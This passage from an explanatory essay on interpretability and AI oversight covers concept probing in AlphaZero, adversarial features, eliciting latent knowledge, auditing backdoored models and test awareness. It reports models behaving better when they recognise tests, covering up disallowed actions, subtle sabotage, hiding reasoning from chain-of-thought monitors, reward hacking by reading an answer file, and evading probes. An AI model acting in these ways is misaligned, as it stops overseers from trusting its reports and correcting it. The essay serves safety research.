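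Probes could read many of the concepts from the trained network. They generally did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network, so the concepts did not come from the probes alone. For many concepts, probe accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The network's evaluations also implied relative piece values close to the ones beginners learn. These results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, at least for concepts that the rules of the game make useful to any player.

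But the match was incomplete. The network's representation of threats came to resemble Stockfish's measure and then moved away from it as AlphaZero got stronger. Accuracy for most concepts stopped rising about halfway through the layers. When the researchers split the activations into parts without using human concepts, they could not explain most of the parts in the later layers.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues found a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without any search (*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*). Their probes recognised strategic concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% by layer 15 of 18. They conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations. That is possible, but a failed probe shows only that the probe could not read the concept at that layer. The last layers need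 to keep only what helps choose a move, so the network may have used the concept earlier and then discarded it.

### Concepts from AlphaZero's own games

Probes for human concepts can't find foreign ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, therefore started from AlphaZero's own choices:

1. **Choosing positions.** They took two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions should depend on knowledge that AlphaZero acquired late in training.
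2. **Finding a vector.** AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers looked for a vector v along which the preferred line has the higher reading at every move t:

   minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + …, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred line and a worse line. Minimising the sum makes most entries of v zero. In practice the inequality needs a margin, since a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it.
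3. **Checking that it can be taught.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions showing the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. **Checking that it is new.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games, and then from the main directions in its activations on human grandmasters' games. They kept v only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always rebuilt it better, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

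About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both checks. To illustrate the second step, suppose the preferred line has the activations (2, 5, 1) and then (3, 4, 1), and a worse line has (1, 5, 2) and then (1, 6, 1). Only the first entry is higher in the preferred line both times, so v = (1, 0, 0) works.

The teaching check included a good control, which was training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The earlier version improved much more when it trained on positions for one concept. The novelty check is weaker because it compares the games that people and AlphaZero play, and people could understand an idea but rarely use it.

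Schut and colleagues then tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
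|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If studying had no effect and each change was as likely to be up as down, at least eight of the ten changes would be improvements about 5% of the time. The result is encouraging but not conclusive. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves. Having some players study unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would test this.

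The example that Schut and colleagues describe in most detail suggests that these concepts are at least partly familiar to people. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to that square. White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would lose the game if the pawn had not moved. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmaster did not think of combining them here. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it applies to which positions. They also admit that the concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

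### Patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes exploit patterns that predict the right answer on ordinary images. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as quirks of the networks.

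A simplified example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and invisible. Suppose pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, and in photographs of cats each of 10,000 pixels is on average 0.01 brighter or darker than usual, in a fixed pattern. In photographs of dogs, the differences are reversed. If each pixel also varies randomly by about 0.1, nobody could see the pattern. But adding up every pixel's difference from its usual brightness, with the sign flipped for pixels that are darker in cats, gives about 100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a random variation of only about 10. Changing every pixel by 0.02 against the cat pattern is enough to turn a typical cat total into a typical dog total.

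Ilyas and colleagues tested their claim by training a new network on images that look mislabelled. They changed each image slightly so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They tested the new network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
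|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the most convincing, because a network that learned from the visible content would have learned to call dogs cats. The network must have learned from the invisible changes instead, and what it learned also worked on unaltered photographs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that, as long as models rely on such patterns, explanations of those models cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to how the models work.

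Later researchers have mostly questioned what these patterns are:

- **Shortcuts for one kind of training.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, used images containing only the invisible patterns to train networks in other ways, such as filling in missing parts of an image. On a set of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, networks that learned to classify from labels kept 64.5% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary images. Networks that learned by matching different views of the same image kept only 7.4%. Visible patterns kept 88.0% and 77.5%.
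- **Interference between ordinary features.** Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that attackers make small changes to many features that overlap with the one they want to affect. If a feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 100 others, raising each of those by 0.1 adds 1 to its reading. In toy networks, more superposition made attacks more effective, and training on attacks reduced superposition.
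- **A mixture of causes.** Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the results with mislabelled images but found that some attacks exploit only the blind spots of one particular network. These usually stopped working when the researchers flipped, cropped or rotated the image. Weak attacks often used blind spots, while stronger ones mostly used patterns that other networks had also learned.

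If Gorton and Lewis are right, many patterns that look alien are familiar features in an unfamiliar mixture, and a method that separated the features would make them readable. Their evidence from a real classifier is indirect, since nobody can measure its superposition. They found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the classifier's activations better if it had been trained on attacks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers a way to combine the two accounts. In a toy network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, training on attacks made the network drop exactly the weak ones, leaving fewer features to share its dimensions. But the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so the experiment may show little about networks that classify photographs.

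The 2021 paper *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* argues that some invisible patterns are closely tied to visible ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether people lack the concept or just can't see the pattern. A person with suitable instruments could measure the pattern in the cat example, but they would understand only that it goes with cats.

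### New words for a model's concepts

Sharkey and colleagues argue that a system that outperforms every human-designed tool in a scientific field probably represents something about the world that people do not know. Their examples include models that predict the structure of proteins, which people cannot do from the sequence alone. The argument is plausible, but Schut and colleagues point out that superhuman ability can also come from more computing power or from new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge. The small network that learned modular addition used a method that surprised researchers, but they could describe it entirely in existing trigonometric terms.

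Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words will often be inadequate and that researchers should invent new ones, as people already do when talking to each other. Chess players say "fork" because describing the position each time would take too long, and "doomscroll" is still used because it is specific enough to be informative and general enough to be useful. New words can also prevent a common mistake, which is to label a neuron "sentiment" when it responds only to roughly what people mean by that word. That label hides the differences, while one such as "sentiment_M", for the machine's version, reminds researchers to look for them.

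To show that new words can refer to a model's concepts, Hewitt and colleagues added words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words. One word controlled the length of answers and another made them more varied. A third stood for the model's own notion of a good answer, so a person could put it in a prompt and study what the model then wrote. The third word is the most relevant to interpretability, but it only gives people a way to refer to the concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that people would still have to learn what it means.

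One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues partly agree, but reply that without a word like "house", communication would be slow and people could not form compounds like "houseboat". Another objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite once machines surpass people, because people do not yet have the concepts behind abilities they lack.

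### Whether people could learn enough of them

People can learn a concept from examples without a definition, which gives some reason for optimism. Children learn "dog" this way, and chess students learn from sets of puzzles on a theme. The grandmasters also learned from a handful of examples, without any explanation. If this generalises, an overseer could ask a model for examples of an unfamiliar concept, study them, and check their own understanding by predicting new cases.

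But the conditions of the chess study favoured teaching. The researchers had already removed concepts that failed the test with a weaker network, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, which makes sense if, as Hewitt and colleagues stress, a new concept has to lie just beyond what the learner already knows. An ordinary club player might have learned nothing from the same puzzles. Even after studying, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves, which would be a poor record for predicting a dangerous system.

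There may also be too many concepts for one person to learn. Each grandmaster studied only three or four. If a system had 10,000 unfamiliar concepts and each took an hour to learn, one person would need about five working years. Some concepts might also make sense only to someone who had already learned many others. Groups of people could divide the work, but then no single person would understand a decision that depended on several specialities. It is also unusually easy in chess to check that a concept is worth learning, because the better plan tends to win, whereas a model's concept for judging an economic policy might take decades to check.

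### A reader that learns what people would say

An overseer could avoid learning the network's concepts by training a second model to translate them into human ones. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at ARC explained in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* why this is difficult. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show, and to do this well it has to represent what is happening in the room. The researchers train another model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations, using cases where people are confident of the answer.

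At least two kinds of reporter would do well in training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and reports what it finds. A human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that instead.

| What happens | What the cameras show | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
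| A thief takes the diamond | empty stand | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

The third case is the important one, but training on it cannot correct the reporter if the people labelling the examples are also fooled. They would label it "yes", which rewards the simulator and penalises the translator. Collecting more labels from the same people does not help. Researchers could stage some thefts and label them correctly, but the reporter might then learn to predict what a better-informed person would say, and still fail on a trick that nobody had thought of.

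Limiting how complicated the reporter can be, as with probes, works if the predictor has a concept much like "diamond", because the translator then needs only a simple readout. The less the predictor's description of the room matches human concepts, the more complicated the translator has to be. If it matches none, a reporter that imitates a person could be simpler, especially if the predictor already models how people think, and the limit would then favour the wrong reporter.

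The same concern applies to any probe or activation oracle that learns from human answers. Schut and colleagues avoided it by using AlphaZero's own choices instead of human labels. But the resulting vectors came without explanations, so grandmasters had to work out their meaning from examples.

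## How much of a readable representation does oversight need, and how much is there?

An overseer probably couldn't learn every unfamiliar concept in a network, but many oversight tasks require much less. How much of the network has to be readable depends mainly on whether the overseer wants to show that something is present or absent.

### Finding something and ruling it out

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden aim with a faithful description of just one part of the network that carries it. To show that the model has no hidden aim, the auditor needs to understand nearly all of the network, because any part left unread could carry one.

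Suppose a model has 500,000 neurons and researchers understand 97% of them, leaving 15,000 they don't understand. Cammarata estimates roughly this level for Qwen3-32B, where 2–4% of neuron poles had no explanation. Suppose also that a hidden behaviour depends on 200 neurons scattered at random through the model, about as many as Arora and colleagues needed for subject–verb agreement. If researchers understand a share p of all the neurons, they understand at least one of the 200 with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰, and all of them with probability p²⁰⁰.

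| Share of neurons understood | Chance of understanding at least one of the 200 | Chance of understanding all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | practically 0 |
| 97% | practically 100% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | practically 100% | 82% |
| 99.99% | practically 100% | 98% |

The calculation is rough. One readable neuron may not reveal the behaviour, as in Neel Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that plays a part in a dangerous plan. But an auditor who understood 194 of the 200 neurons might see clearly what the group was for. Hidden behaviour may also tend to use the neurons that are hardest to read, which would make it harder to rule out than the table suggests. Combinations of neurons make the problem worse, because the 15,000 unexplained neurons take part in about 7.4 billion of the model's 125 billion pairs.

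An auditor also has to cover the possible inputs. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether researchers might be able to explain a network on each small region of its inputs without having an explanation that holds for all inputs. Then an overseer would need to know which explanation applies to a new input, and would have none for an input outside the regions already studied.

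Researchers can argue that a model lacks a behaviour without reading everything in it, by measuring how often a method finds behaviours that were planted on purpose. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a method flags half of those models and 1% of the others. A flagged model then has about an 85% chance of having a hidden aim, while the chance for an unflagged model falls only from 10% to about 5%. If the method detected 99% of hidden aims, that chance would fall to about 0.1%. But the detection rate is measured on planted aims, and a real one might be harder to find.

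Many hoped-for uses of interpretability involve ruling things out. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might make it possible to systematically block all jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and to better bound the range of errors a model could make. Both goals need near-complete coverage of the model. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

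### Neurons as detectors and auditing tools

Partial understanding is already useful for finding things. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether the neurons of open models could replace tools that need training. Either an AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate each one most, its automated description, and the words the J-lens gives for its output.

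These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore still the better choice for familiar kinds of harm. Neurons could be more useful for harms that nobody has collected examples of, because they are already in the model and need no labels. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, which makes sense because a neuron already adds a fixed vector to the residual stream.

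According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both deployed jailbreak defences in which a probe on the model's activations does the first check. These probes use orders of magnitude less compute than a language model classifier. Such a probe needs to recognise only one thing, so we can infer little from its success about how much of the network is readable.

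Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to audit fine-tuned models, by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. They studied three kinds of deliberately altered model:

- **Backdoors.** The model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger.
- **Emergent misalignment.** Training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the model misbehave much more widely.
- **Subliminal learning.** The model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. For example, training on sequences of numbers can make a model fond of cats.

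The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from the original training, so descriptions of the original model's neurons should still help auditors understand the altered one.

These cases are easier than a real audit, however. Narrow training on a single behaviour may leave an unusually strong trace, and the auditor has a clean version of the model to compare with. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a similar comparison using sparse autoencoder units. It picks the units whose activity differs most between two models, steers the model with each one, and has a language model judge whether the unexpected behaviour appears. OpenAI notes that the units that change most do not necessarily cause the behaviour, and that the approach works only with two closely related models. A developer usually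 has earlier versions of its own models, but if a model acquired an aim gradually over its whole training, there might be no version without it.

Shone and Dunlap's results on unlearning are probably the most relevant to safety. Unlearning means training a model to forget something, such as hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, and researchers usually judge its success by how far the model's test score falls. Shone and Dunlap examined the internals of publicly available unlearned models and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The unlearning that generalised best seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. Shone and Dunlap did not have to understand the whole model to cast doubt on the conclusion, drawn from low test scores, that the knowledge was gone.

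### Whether a model suspects a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them and behaves better as a result. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a case with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

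The team understood very little else about what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and did not need to. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The experiment is strong evidence that the 0% rate was too low, but weaker evidence for 8%, because the vector only partly suppressed the awareness and may have changed the model in other ways. Google DeepMind's team considers these possible side effects the core difficulty in such experiments. Subtracting unrelated vectors of the same size would help, since doing so should not raise the rate if the awareness is what matters.

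Researchers can also read such suspicions without changing the model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how often the descriptions from an NLA suggested that Claude thought it was in an evaluation:

| Setting | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| A test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding problems | 26% of problems |
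| Real conversations whose users had agreed to their use in training | less than 1% |

In the destructive-actions test, Claude never wrote down that it suspected a test, so someone who read only its reasoning would have missed this.

NLAs also produce false claims, so a single description proves little. The difference between 26% and less than 1% is more convincing, because a verbalizer that mentioned tests at random would mention them equally often in both settings. But benchmark problems look different from ordinary conversations, so the verbalizer, itself a capable language model, could have worked out that the text came from a test even when this played no part in what Claude was doing. NLAs and the J-lens agree about where Opus 4.6 suspected a test, which makes it less likely that this explains the whole difference.

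The figures also can't show that Claude was unaware in the other 74% of coding problems. In some of them it may have represented the test in a form that the NLA did not put into words.

### Investigations and outside audits

In 2026, AI companies also had to explain real incidents, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Anthropic's interpretability team has put a lot of work into investigating such cases, including several cybersecurity incidents and one during testing by the UK AI Security Institute. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of its situation influenced the decision.

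Partial understanding suits this work well because the investigators already know what the model did and at which token, and they usually have a few rival explanations. For example, the model may have represented the system it attacked as real, or as a simulation. Finding a reading that distinguishes between these explanations is much easier than searching a whole network for something unspecified.

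Audits before release are harder because auditors don't yet know what to look for. *AI Safety at the Frontier* describes research in which such audits caught models that engaged in overt sabotage, but automated agents working alone missed subtle sabotage, so people had to read the transcripts to find it.

Outside organisations are now getting access to models' internals as well. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to analyse the internals of its models, mainly for monitoring and debugging training runs. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims:

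1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI used them internally.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The first three claims are about absence. Unsuspicious readings alone can't establish the third, however many there are, though one clear case of subversion could refute it. The claim about detectability therefore matters most, because if subversive reasoning would reliably show up, a search that finds none is evidence that there is none.

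### When models write less of their reasoning down

Developers have so far relied heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This works less well if the model can reason without writing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (TIME, November 2026) that models can be selective about what they put in their chain of thought when they suspect that someone is watching.

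Lindsey argues that this makes reading activations more urgent, which seems right, because an overseer who loses one source of evidence has more need of another. But the evidence that reading activations works comes mostly from short problems. In questions like the one about the animal that spins webs, researchers could often use the J-lens to read the step that the model did not write down. If longer silent reasoning works the same way, much of it should be readable. It might not, because the lens can miss computations that have become automatic, and a model might get better at silent reasoning by making more of its steps automatic.

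Some researchers want to use internal signals in training as well as in monitoring. Goodfire gave models mathematics puzzles and a file containing the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training, which rewarded success, taught the models to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then added a penalty when a probe detected signs of cheating inside the model, and says this sharply reduces the problem. So far it has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

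Penalising a model when a probe detects cheating could make its internals harder to read. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by representing cheating in a way that the probe does not detect, and training rewards both equally. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* raised this as a general limit on methods that find a signal and then optimise against it. Another commenter thought that, in the worst case, an AI might encrypt its thoughts, which would leave an overseer with nothing to read. Encryption would take more than moving a representation to a different direction, but it is one of the few scenarios in which readable representations could exist early in training and disappear later.

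### How much of a leading model anyone understands

Jacob Hilton estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models. He was responding to Cammarata's essay, which, according to Newsroom America, he thought gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate looks very different from Cammarata's claim that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function.

These figures do not contradict each other, because explaining what each neuron does explains only part of what a network does. In the model with 500,000 neurons, someone who had explained every neuron, and how 10 million pairs of them work together, would have covered only 0.008% of the pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, so this percentage is an unfair measure of understanding, but researchers have not agreed on a fairer one. Hilton's figure is best treated as an expert's judgement that researchers'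 current descriptions are tiny compared with a full account. It probably also reflects ARC's demanding standard for an explanation.

Cammarata claims less than some of his admirers do. An OpenAI employee quoted in thezvi's commentary hoped that the essay would help turn alignment into "a 'normal science'". Many interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, reacted much more calmly. Cammarata has since said that some people took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He is more optimistic than Chris Olah, who is quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) as saying that a large fraction of neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

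### Whether a full account is possible and whether to look for one

Research groups have made different choices about whether to aim for a complete understanding of neural networks, but those choices depend more on resources and timing than on whether a full readable account exists.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from complete reverse-engineering during 2025, towards what it calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. The team was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, its own included, and gave several reasons why near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach:

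- The reconstruction error of learned dictionaries shows no sign of going away.
- Parts of a network compensate for one another, so switching one off rarely gives a clean answer about what it does.
- Models now act over many steps, sample their own text and use outside tools. Explaining a single pass through the network therefore covers only a small part of what produces the behaviour.
- Training networks to be readable from the start, as with weight-sparse transformers, shows no sign of becoming cheap enough for the leading models.

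These obstacles make a description hard to find or check, but they don't show that none exists. The team says it cannot rule out that the ambitious goal would succeed with enough time and investment. However, it wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it gives special weight to the possibility that very capable AI arrives in two to five years.

Nanda, who leads the team, put it more strongly in an interview with Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic world in which researchers understand enough of a model's messiness to give the "robust guarantees" that some people want. Incomplete coverage is most damaging to guarantees, so he could be pessimistic about them and still be optimistic about detection.

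Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, still defends complete understanding as a goal, though he writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that it "might not even be possible". He defends it because the payoff would be large. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and a fix that works for unknown reasons could stop working at any time. He compares relying on such fixes to repairing a program by changing settings at random until the fault goes away. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will fail.

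The commenter who objected that nobody can hold all the detail of a large model in mind liked much of this research, but thought nobody could obtain the benefit Gao was pointing to. The commenter had once seen more promise in a weaker aim, in which people give answers that are well supported but not proved. This is hard in practice because parts of a model compensate for one another and some attention heads push against the right answer. The commenter also asked why anyone would still call this aim ambitious. The objection is strong against guarantees, but much weaker against the claim that people would catch more problems with a deeper understanding than with a shallow one.

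Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 describes a similar change of priorities at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise. Models are becoming harder to monitor, and this and recent incidents are reasons to do the safety work now, even without a full account of a network.

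Gao and Google DeepMind's team also disagree about how to measure progress. The team argues that researchers should judge even ambitious work by whether it helps with practical tasks rather than by its reconstruction error, since nobody knows how small that error needs to be. One such task is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it. Gao prefers strict measures of the explanations themselves, such as replacing a model's real activations with ones predicted from the explanations and checking whether the model gets worse.

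The practical tasks are better for testing claims that something is present, because somebody has planted it and can check the answer. The team warns that a lie detector could score perfectly on such a task by catching only open admissions like "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. Gao's measures are better for testing claims that something is absent, because they penalise explanations for leaving out any part of the network, including parts that nobody thought to test.
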